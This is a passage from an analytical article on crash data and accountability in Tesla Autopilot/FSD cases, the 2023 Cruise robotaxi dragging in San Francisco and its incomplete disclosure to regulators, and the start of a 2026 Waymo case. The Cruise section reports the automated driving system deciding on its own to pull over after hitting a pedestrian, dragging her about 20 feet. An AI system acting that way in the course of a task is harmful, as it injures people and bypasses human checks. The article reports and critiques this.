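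Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* uses the trial transcripts to describe the rest of the search. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer working for the plaintiffs, recovered the file's name, its location on Tesla's server and its hash, a short string of characters that identifies its contents. With these details, the plaintiffs could subpoena the server logs for that specific file. Tesla produced the file in May 2025, as a hearing on sanctions approached. The logs showed that it had been on the server since 9:16 p.m. Florida time (6:16 p.m. Pacific) on the day of the crash, two minutes after the recorded crash time.

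An Autopilot engineer's testimony doesn't fit easily with this ending. The engineer said that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. The file may have existed in more than one place on Tesla's systems, but the published accounts don't explain the discrepancy.

### Both sides liked the video

Greentheonly turned the recovered data into an annotated video for the jury. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and planned a path straight through the SUV. Joel Smith, Tesla's attorney, told jurors the recording proved McGee had time to react if he had been watching. Brett Schreiber, an attorney for the plaintiffs, argued that it showed the car had failed to warn its driver that the road was about to end.

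The detection distances alone don't support Smith's argument. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet per second, so the Model S detected the SUV less than two seconds before reaching it and the pedestrian about 1.3 seconds before. Stopping from that speed takes roughly 150 feet of hard braking on a dry road, and a surprised driver needs a second or more to touch the brake. Smith's argument has to rest on what an attentive driver could have seen from further back. Signs and reflectors marked the end of the road, and McGee admitted that he wasn't looking.

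The plaintiffs' best evidence was about what Autopilot did before it detected anybody. Electrek reports that the recovered map data marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone" (Autosteer is the steering part of Autopilot). Autopilot stayed on anyway. The log contained no manual steering or braking by McGee and no alert telling him to take over, though Moore found that the system could give one.

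If McGee was pressing the accelerator, that could explain why the car didn't slow down, but not why Autopilot remained available on a road where its own map restricted its use, or why he got no warning. The jury could therefore accept both the override and the complaint about Autopilot's design.

### Clumsy or deliberate

Smith said that Tesla had been "clumsy" with the data and had hidden nothing. He called the episode a "perfect storm" and said the company would never have concealed a recording that helped its own case. Adam Boumel, another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, thought the failures had to be intentional because there was "too much going on."

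The presiding judge, Beth Bloom, found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it. In its headline, Electrek accuses Tesla of lying, which goes well beyond her finding.

Smith's point about motive is weaker than it sounds, because the same recording also contained some of the plaintiffs' strongest evidence. His "perfect storm" also had to include the letter, the service-centre visit and several years of wrong answers in the lawsuit. But the technician testified that he had never before been asked to extract data from an Autopilot computer, which sounds more like confusion than a plot. The judge's position seems about right on the public evidence. Whatever the motive, cars need better custody of data, because for five years the only organisation that could readily have produced the file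 was the one defending the lawsuit.

### How 33 percent became $243 million

In August 2025, after less than a day of deliberation, the jury put 33 percent of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These are Tesla's shares of losses that the jury valued at about three times as much.

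| | Benavides Leon's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages in full | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, Tesla only | | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is $42.57 million, which some accounts give as $42.5 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla does not have to pay his 67 percent. The $200 million in punitive damages makes up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes, so the dispute since the trial has been largely about that award.

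At the end of August 2025, Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. In its motion, Tesla discussed the dispute over the snapshot at length and called it an "irrelevant issue". A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict a good deal. Judge Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

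Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, with support from several outside groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which several business groups say the verdict would create a duty to fit cars with features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, and points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The jury's division of fault proves little by itself, because punitive damages depend on the company's own conduct, and a company with a minor share of the blame for a crash may still have behaved badly.

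The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least apply a Florida limit on punitive damages of three times the compensatory damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. The limit would be about $128 million if the court based it on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, saving the company about $72 million, but $387 million if based on the full amount, which would leave the award unchanged.

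In September 2026, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's presentation misled McGee about its safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was undecided at that time.

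### A pedal at 100 percent

Michael Butler, 44, was delivering food in a 2025 Model 3 on 19 June 2026. Shortly after 8 p.m., his car reached the end of a residential street in Katy, where drivers have to turn right, but it continued straight. It went through the brick front of a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside.

Butler told investigators that the last thing he remembered was driving on a highway with FSD on. He told medical staff that he had put the car in self-driving mode and then "passed out". Four days after the crash, Tesla said publicly that its data showed he had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator.

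The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, supports Tesla on that point. Butler had engaged FSD, then "manually overrode" it before the crash by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100 percent. The car crashed at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* calls this independent confirmation. It is partly independent, because the NTSB relied on data recovered from the vehicle rather than a Tesla executive's statement. A neighbourhood security camera also recorded the car's path. But the pedal reading still comes from Tesla's own sensor and computer, and Tesla is a party to the investigation.

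The criminal complaint gives a fuller sequence. Sheriff's investigators seized the car with Butler's consent and downloaded its airbag control module, which holds the EDR, along with dashcam video and a record of the steering, brake and accelerator. Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* summarises what they say happened:

1. Butler switched on FSD after a delivery. Approaching a stop sign, he pressed the accelerator and the car continued through the intersection.
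2. On Rose Hollow Lane, FSD signalled left and began steering into a side street, towards his next delivery.
3. Butler pressed the accelerator with gradually increasing force. The steering wheel moved from the left turn to straight ahead, and the car missed the turn.
4. He held the pedal fully down for about six seconds. The car reached about 73 mph, hit a kerb, left the ground and struck the house.

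He did not touch the brake in the last minute.

### Overriding the speed without switching off the steering

A Tesla driver who presses the accelerator may have taken over only the speed, although in ordinary speech overriding a machine means taking over from it. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, lists three ways to disengage the system: pressing the brake, pressing a button on the steering wheel, or steering manually. Pressing the accelerator isn't on the list. Elsewhere the chapter says drivers may "assist the system by lightly applying the accelerator" when it fails to move off properly from a stop sign or traffic light. Tesla's American manual for the Model S has the same list.

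The Katy investigator understood it the same way, writing in the complaint that a driver who presses the pedal gains control of the speed, while FSD keeps control of the steering and the destination. Suppose FSD is taking a car round a bend at 25 mph and the driver presses the pedal to go 35. The car speeds up, and the software continues to steer. A log that records only "FSD on" or "FSD off" cannot show this shared control. A reviewer needs separate records of whether the driver or the software commanded the speed, the steering and the brakes.

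Some press reports of the NTSB's findings missed this distinction. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) said in its headline that a human was steering the car. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concluded that the finding "clears" the software. The NTSB made neither claim. Its preliminary report describes a pedal press and a speed, does not mention who was steering, and leaves the probable cause open.

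The car started a left turn and then straightened out, which raises the question of who was steering. If FSD keeps steering when a driver presses the accelerator, pressing it does not by itself explain why the wheel straightened. Butler may have turned the wheel himself, which by Tesla's manual would have disengaged FSD. Or the software may have aborted the turn because the car was suddenly going too fast to make it. The two would look the same from outside, but a record of the force Butler applied to the wheel, or a log of the software's steering commands, could distinguish them. Neither the NTSB's report nor the published account of the complaint includes such a record.

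This uncertainty doesn't make Butler's claim that the car sped out of his control believable. Whoever straightened the wheel, the car was going that fast because Butler pressed the accelerator, and Avila would quite possibly have lived if it had been going 30 mph.

### What a foot on the pedal proves

If the sensor worked, a reading of 100 percent means something held the accelerator fully down. Investigators found no stuck pedal, mechanical failure or interference from the floor mat, so it was almost certainly Butler's foot. The reading doesn't show what he intended, whether he was conscious or whether he knew which pedal he was pressing.

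Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July 2026. In Texas, the offence carries two to 20 years in prison and requires recklessness, meaning the defendant was aware of a serious risk and ignored it. Prosecutors therefore need evidence of his state of mind, and most of what they have comes from outside the driving log. In the weeks before the crash, somebody used Butler's phone to search for phrases such as "Tesla fsd too timid". Tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs.

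The searches are good evidence that the driver was impatient with FSD. Impatience explains pressing the accelerator at the stop sign fairly well, but it explains six seconds of full power towards a row of houses much less well, because an impatient delivery driver would be trying to reach the next address.

Electrek (2026) proposed a different explanation soon after the crash. In this account, FSD does something the driver doesn't expect near the turn. He hurries to intervene and, because he hasn't been using the pedals, presses the accelerator instead of the brake. The car surges, and he panics and presses harder. The lack of any braking fits this explanation as well as the prosecution's, because a driver who believes his foot is already on the brake has no reason to look for it.

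The gradual increase in pressure counts against pedal confusion as the initial cause, since a panicked stamp on the pedal should look more abrupt. But a driver can press the accelerator deliberately and then make a mistake when the car misses its turn, and nothing published so far rules that out. Fainting is also hard to rule out completely, because a brief faint can leave no signs for a hospital to find. However, Butler reported no history of fainting, and the medical evidence does not support his claim.

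Video of Butler's face would help more than further analysis of the pedal. In Tempe, the inward-facing camera recorded information missing from the driving log. According to Tesla's manual, a cabin camera monitors the driver's attention whenever FSD is engaged, and the car issues warnings if the driver keeps looking away. The published account of the complaint mentions footage from forward-facing and driver-door cameras but none from the cabin. If cabin footage or a log of those warnings survives, it could show whether Butler's eyes were open.

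Avila's family has sued Butler for negligence and Tesla for defective design, as Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* reports. Convicting Butler would not end the claim against Tesla. The Key Largo jury put two thirds of the blame on a driver who had admitted his inattention and still found the company liable for the rest. Even pedal confusion might help the family, if they could persuade a jury that Tesla should have expected it from people whose car does most of the driving. Tesla would reasonably answer that no manufacturer can make a car safe when the driver floors the accelerator on a residential street. The pedal reading doesn't show whether the software could or should have been designed to refuse the command. NHTSA has opened a special investigation of the crash alongside the NTSB's.

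### Clute: "Verified Engaged" at 104 mph

On 20 May 2026, a month before the Katy crash, another 2025 Model 3 left a road in Clute, Texas, broke through a park fence and hit an empty swimming pool complex. The car caught fire and the driver, Steven Alvarez, 23, died. ABC13's *Brazoswood ISD staff member identified as victim in deadly crash* (2026) reported that police preliminarily believed he had suffered a medical episode. Nobody publicly mentioned driver assistance.

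Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* that his site, Electrek, later found the crash among nearly 4,000 that Tesla had reported under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Tesla listed the automation as "Verified Engaged", the speed before the crash as 104 mph and the road type as a street. It withheld the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved area as confidential business information. The public can't tell whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD.

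Because of the order's 30-second window, "Verified Engaged" doesn't necessarily mean that software was controlling the car when it left the road. At 104 mph a car covers nearly a mile in 30 seconds. The label also doesn't show whether the driver or the software chose the speed. Tesla's manual says that a driver can activate FSD only below 85 mph, and neither system would normally pick 104 mph on a town street, so the most likely explanation is that the driver pressed the accelerator. Pplware's *Tesla confirma*, a Portuguese report on the case, raises the possibility that the driver fell ill and pressed it involuntarily. That would reconcile Tesla's filing with what the police believe, but it's a guess until somebody publishes the pedal data.

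Tesla reported that it had telematics (data sent from the car to the company) for the crash, so it may well know the answer. In Katy, where the equivalent reading implicated the driver, Tesla announced it within four days. Two crashes aren't enough to show that Tesla releases only data that helps it, and the national publicity about Katy gave it an obvious reason to respond. But Lambert reports that Tesla makes the same redactions in 99.9 percent of its crash reports, so outsiders normally see a pedal reading only when Tesla chooses to release it or when police or a court obtain it. They should treat any reading Tesla volunteers as a selection from a larger record.

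### Forensic copies, hashes and hash chains

The first step in custody is to preserve the original, so examiners copy a memory chip bit for bit, including the space that the computer treats as empty, and work only on the copy. An ordinary file transfer from McGee's car would have missed the unlinked snapshot, because the computer no longer listed it.

They then calculate a hash of the copy. A hash function takes data of any length and produces a short, fixed-length string, and changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different string. If two experts calculate the same hash a year apart, they are looking at the same data. The hash on McGee's car was particularly valuable because it described the file as it existed on the night of the crash. Anyone could hash the file that Tesla finally produced and compare the two. (The car used an old function, SHA-1. Researchers showed in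 2017 that they could create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but forging a match for a file that already exists is a much harder task, and nobody has publicly managed it.)

A hash can reveal only changes made after someone calculates it. Even if the copy made in 2024 matched the Autopilot computer at that time, it could not show that the computer was unchanged since 2019, and somebody had switched the computer on at the service centre in between.

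A hash chain starts the protection earlier, while the car is still writing its log. The computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself together with the previous hash:

new hash = hash(new entry + previous hash)

A toy example shows the effect. The chain starts from 7, and each new value is the last three digits of the previous value times 31 plus the pedal reading. Suppose somebody later changes the second reading from 40 percent to 10.

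| Entry | Original pedal reading | Original chain value | Altered pedal reading | Recalculated chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 217 | 0 | 217 |
| 2 | 40 | 767 | **10** | **737** |
| 3 | 100 | 877 | 100 | **947** |
| 4 | 100 | 287 | 100 | **457** |

The third and fourth readings haven't changed, but their chain values have, because each value depends on everything before it. A reviewer who kept only the final value, 287, can tell that somebody has altered the log. Deleting the second entry would also break the chain. Nobody knows a practical way to cheat a real hash function, though anybody can cheat this toy formula with a little arithmetic.

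The company can tamper with the log undetected if it alone keeps the final hash. It can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the last few entries, and the chain will still be consistent. The car therefore has to send its latest hash and entry count at short intervals to someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an insurer. The recipient doesn't need the data, and a hash reveals no trade secrets.

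Such a receipt would have made the Key Largo dispute much shorter. If an outsider had held a hash of a log entry recording that the car had sent a snapshot to Tesla, the plaintiffs could have checked the log against it and asked for the snapshot in 2019. Instead, they got the same information five years later from a damaged computer that the police happened to have kept. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he couldn't repeat the recovery on a car that crashed today.

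Checking a hash chain can reveal that someone removed a reading from the log, because the later hashes no longer match. It cannot reveal that the car never took a reading or that a faulty sensor recorded the wrong value. If the Model 3 in Katy never recorded the force of Butler's hands on the steering wheel, an unbroken chain could show that nobody had tampered with the log, but investigators would still not know who straightened the wheel.

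## San Francisco, 2023: a Cruise robotaxi's decision to pull over

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty robotaxi belonging to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit the woman, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it moved forward again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

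The car's automated driving system made two decisions that should be judged separately. Before the first impact, it kept accelerating beside a pedestrian who was stuck in traffic, but another driver's mistake explains most of what happened next. After the impact, the system decided to move again, and no other driver contributed to that decision.

Most of the public evidence is in Cruise's (2024) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid robotaxi rides. The filing contains two reports that Cruise commissioned. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash, and Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's report before releasing it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, examined what Cruise told regulators afterwards. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and the table below mostly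 follows that timeline.

| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Slowing for a red light | Lidar detects the woman; the software correctly labels her a pedestrian |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the far crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic |
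| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | About 17.6 | The software loses its continuous track of her |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | About 19 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and a slight steer to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
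| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | The software detects a problem with the wheels and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest |

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

By the time the software braked, it had mostly lost track of the pedestrian and was reacting to an unidentified object in the road ahead.

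Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a car that waited until she was in front of it would have had to request braking immediately. The Cruise car took another half-second to do so. Braking within that half-second might have reduced the force of the impact, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

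Koopman argues that the Cruise car could have stopped in time. Measured from when the woman landed, that is true only if the computer could react instantly. His argument is stronger for the events before she landed. The Nissan hit her a few feet from the Cruise car, in view of its cameras, and the Cruise car could have begun braking at any point in the next two seconds and still stopped short of her. Its software had predicted paths for both the woman and the Nissan, and from 4.8 seconds before impact those paths were consistent with a collision. But the software checked them only for conflicts with the Cruise car's path, not with each other.

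Exponent says in its summary that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds.

Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, a total of more than the 2.9 seconds available. But adding the two overstates the time a driver needed, and the NTSB's estimate for Tempe seems to contain the same error. Using the 0.78-second figure, a driver had about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact to reach the brake. A driver who reacted in two seconds, the fast end of Exponent's range, would just have managed it, but most drivers would not have, so Exponent's conclusion still holds by a smaller margin.

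Koopman also objects to how the car approached the crosswalk. It sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the woman was crossing its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. But if she had seen the Nissan coming and run back, she would have run in front of an accelerating car. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to keep the pedestrian safe. Koopman thinks the car may have broken this law, though its wording is open to interpretation. San Francisco police cited only the woman and the Nissan's driver, whom they found "most at fault".

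The Nissan's driver deserves most of the blame for the first impact. Cruise's car did about as well as an ordinary driver would have, which is a modest standard for a machine whose sensors continuously cover all directions.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software first determined whether the car had hit something, and then whether the object was large, such as a vehicle. It treated any other object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle. Next it used the tracks of nearby objects from just before contact to work out which side of the car had been hit. It used these and other inputs to estimate the collision's severity and select a way to stop. After a severe collision, the car was to make an emergency stop on the spot. After a milder one, it could make an "outermost lane stop", in which it drives on to a place at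 the side of the road.

The front bumper hit the woman, but the software recorded a side impact. She was so low and close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car and chose the milder response of pulling over.

The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so it met the location requirement for the manoeuvre it had chosen. However, a second error, a mislabelled lane edge in its map, led the software to calculate that the car had further to go. With a correct map, the car might well have stayed where it was, despite the mistake about the side impact.

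According to Exponent, losing the "pedestrian" label made no difference at this stage because the software treated any small object as it would a person. That makes the design look worse, because its rules let the car drive away from a side impact without human approval, even after what the software treated as a collision with a vulnerable person.

Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", although SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimises it. Pulling over reduces the risk that another vehicle will hit a stationary robotaxi. It also clears the road, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic. But the manoeuvre is safe only if the car can reliably detect whether anyone is in front of it or underneath it. Detection is least reliable immediately after a collision, when the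 sensors may be unable to see the person the car has just hit. Koopman would require the car to establish where every vulnerable person is before it moves.

Resistance from the woman's body ended the manoeuvre. The car's traction control reacted to it 3.8 seconds after impact. The left rear wheel had begun rotating at a different speed from the others, and at 5.8 seconds the software classified this as a loss of driving capability and ordered a stop, which took another three seconds. The software never detected that a person was under the car, although a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Without the wheel problem, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

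Exponent criticizes this decision much more strongly than the first. It says an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems for a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary that night.

### What the remote assistants saw

Cruise's remote assistants worked in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car sent them a three-second video within seconds of the impact, and according to Koopman, they were connected to its live video and audio within five seconds. A 14-second video followed at 9:32 p.m., but it did not include the pullover.

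The assistants in Scottsdale could not realistically have prevented the dragging. The car began moving 1.83 seconds after impact and had already issued the command to stop by 5.8 seconds, so an assistant who connected at five seconds would have had less than a second to understand the scene and act. The assistants could have helped only if the car had waited for them, which its rules didn't require.

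Cruise's accounts of when remote assistance connected to the car differ slightly. On the morning after the crash, the company's chief operating officer told colleagues that the car had moved before remote assistance connected. Two weeks later, Cruise told the California DMV that remote assistance was connected when the car moved and that the car had made the decision by itself. Both accounts could be roughly right if remote assistance connected partway through the manoeuvre.

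According to Quinn Emanuel, notes for a meeting with NHTSA on 3 October show that Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, proposed saying that remote assistance had characterised the crash as a minor collision, for which a pullover was permissible. If the notes are accurate, the draft answer attributed the software's decision to the remote staff. The timeline in the vehicle's log rules that out, because the car stood still for a twentieth of a second, too short a time for a person to have made that judgement.

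Koopman found no sign that the remote assistants or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services after the car stopped. A bystander's call reached dispatchers at 9:31. When firefighters and police arrived, they spoke to an assistant through the car and said it should stay where it was. But Cruise's incident team in San Francisco rated the crash a minor collision at 9:49, based on what remote assistance had reported, and did not raise it to the most serious category until 11:31.

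It remains unclear what the assistants knew at that point. On 10 and 12 October, a Cruise employee interviewed members of the remote team and took notes. One operator described the woman being thrown onto the bonnet and added, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Neither remark proves that the operator knew the woman was under the car. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

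Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*, quotes another agent who was in the control room that evening. The agent left the room for a while after seeing the 14-second video, and said that nobody from Cruise ever contacted them about the crash. Cruise interviewed some of its human witnesses late and did not interview others, although it could replay the car's sensor data repeatedly.

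### Six versions of the crash

By the next morning, Cruise had six versions of the video:

- Three seconds, which the car sent to remote assistance at once.
- Fourteen seconds, from 9:32 p.m., with the Nissan's impact and the woman's fall into the Cruise car's path.
- Twenty-one seconds, from 10:04 p.m., a slowed-down version for reporters that stopped at about the moment the Cruise car reached her.
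- Four seconds, from 1:06 a.m., with only the Nissan hitting her.
- Twelve seconds, from 3:21 a.m., which ended before the Cruise car hit her.
- Forty-five seconds, from nine cameras, the only version that includes the dragging.

Cruise had this evidence but was slow to look at it, whereas Tesla claimed to have lost its evidence after Key Largo. The 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified staff only after processing all the car's other data, so the link reached them at 6:28. More than 100 photographs and videos from the scene, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path, were in the company's incident database by 2:23. Over 100 employees opened that database during the day, but it did not record which files they viewed.

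Wood worked out what had happened from remote assistance centre data, without the full video. At 3:45 a.m., he told 77 colleagues in a group chat that the car had driven forward another one or two car lengths. When somebody asked whether the pedestrian was under it at the time, he answered, "I believe so". At 6:00, staff discussed the dragging in a meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

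Around that time Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, suggested that engineers run a counterfactual replay to simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. He thought the result could be "quite powerful". The simulation might have been a fair comparison of drivers, but it could not explain why the Cruise car had moved with a woman underneath it.

Cruise's senior leaders did not change the company's press statement. For the rest of the day, its press staff kept showing reporters the 21-second video and saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". In the log, this stop lasts a twentieth of a second.

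### Letting the video speak for itself

On 3 October, Wood played the video in four online meetings with officials. Cruise planned to show the full version, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. The staff did not intend to bring up the dragging unless asked.

| Time | Officials | What happened to the video | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transport adviser | Played with connection problems | No |
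| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Kept freezing or going blank; once, Wood paused it after the impact and did not resume | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | California DMV and Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | Played up to six times without trouble | Yes, after officials asked |

Wood was using his home internet connection, and Cruise's staff knew it had failed at an important moment. After the NHTSA meeting, one of the company's lawyers wrote that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected questions once NHTSA had the complete file, which Cruise uploaded at 1:40 that afternoon. In the preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel had called that second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but the team's prepared answers had her telling NHTSA that Cruise had found no fault in the car's response.

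The 3:30 meeting is the best evidence that the plan could work. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four employees present had never seen the full video, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

Even when a video plays properly, viewers can come away with different impressions, so a company that understands a recording has to tell a regulator where to look. This video is silent, and the dragging is visible in one of nine small panels. Cruise's vice president for global government affairs watched it with the mayor's adviser and noticed the car move, but not the dragging. At the 11:30 meeting, the chief legal officer sat beside the DMV's director and watched the officials' faces instead of the screen. He says he left still unaware of the dragging. Some employees, however, recalled that officials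 had looked away in shock.

What the DMV saw is still uncertain. Its officials say the footage ended with the car's first stop, and one Cruise employee who attended the meeting told Quinn Emanuel the same. The other Cruise employees there said Wood had shown the full video, though some could not say whether it had played to the end. The meeting agenda linked to the 12-second version. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and confirmed that he had the 45-second file and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not tell which video he had played or for how long.

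A later remark by an official seems to help Cruise. On 13 October, the company showed the DMV a nine-minute video from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the impact and pullover most clearly. The official objected that this was not the video they had seen before and asked for the nine-camera view. The remark is consistent with officials having seen the full version earlier, but the 12-second and 14-second versions also had nine panels. Nobody recorded the shared screen, so no recording shows which version was played.

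A Cruise employee and a CPUC analyst also gave conflicting accounts of a call on 3 October. The employee said that he offered to play the full video and that the analyst declined. The analyst swore that the employee made no such offer. Two internal messages support the employee, but neither is from the day of the call. The CPUC received the video on 19 October. Cruise's written account mentioned the pullover but left out the dragging.

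### Withholding, or bad judgement?

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement. The DMV said it had learned of that movement from another agency, and that the omission had prevented it from judging promptly whether the cars were safe.

Quinn Emanuel agreed that Cruise should have told regulators about the dragging in words, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But it concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the day after the crash and showed it to city officials that afternoon, which would have been a poor way to hide it from the DMV, since city agencies talk to state ones.

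The argument is reasonable for the original plan but much weaker for what followed. People can set out to disclose something and then keep quiet once they realise that nobody has noticed. Quinn Emanuel heard second-hand that an employee who attended the DMV meeting had said, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". The firm accepted some evidence that two senior employees were relieved, but held that relief afterwards did not prove an intention to deceive at the start. That is correct, but the DMV's complaint covered ten days of silence as well as one meeting. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators.

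The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that General Motors (GM) was also Quinn Emanuel's client. The law firm's report quotes Cruise's internal messages at length but contains nothing about discussions inside GM, even though it credits GM with urging Cruise to mention the dragging in its third report to NHTSA. Smith also notes that the layoffs had made some witnesses unavailable, and that the lawyers said their findings could change.

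Smith's strongest criticism is that Cruise misled the public through the press, and at some point did so deliberately, whatever happened in the meetings with regulators. He thinks the report's details prove this but its conclusion is too lenient on the company. The evidence supports him. By 6:45 a.m., Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging. They discussed whether to correct the statement and decided against it, a decision that had nothing to do with connection problems.

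Smith also objects to the redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. But Smith is impatient with people who describe the incident only as a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, because that omits the driver who hit her and fled, just as Cruise's statement omitted the dragging.

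### The penalties

Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise later cut 24 percent of its workforce. The company settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews. It offered the CPUC $75,000 in January 2024 to resolve the accusation that it had withheld information, and later proposed $112,500.

The federal penalties concerned Cruise's written reports. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash, and Cruise's first two reports left out the pullover and the dragging. A paralegal drafted the first report, which the deputy general counsel and a communications director had to approve. He said he had not known about the pullover or the dragging. In September 2024, NHTSA announced that Cruise would pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reporting.

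That November, federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms. The company admitted intent ten months after its lawyers reported that they could not establish any. However, a company may admit more in such an agreement than prosecutors could have proved in court, and the admission does not settle what Wood or his colleagues intended when the video froze.

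## Austin, 2026: a remote assistant's wrong answer to a Waymo robotaxi

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a question about the bus to a remote assistant and waited for the answer. The answer was wrong, and the car acted on it by driving past the bus, though it hit nobody. In the San Francisco incident, Cruise's remote assistants had connected too late to affect what the car did.

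### The exchange on East Oltorf Street

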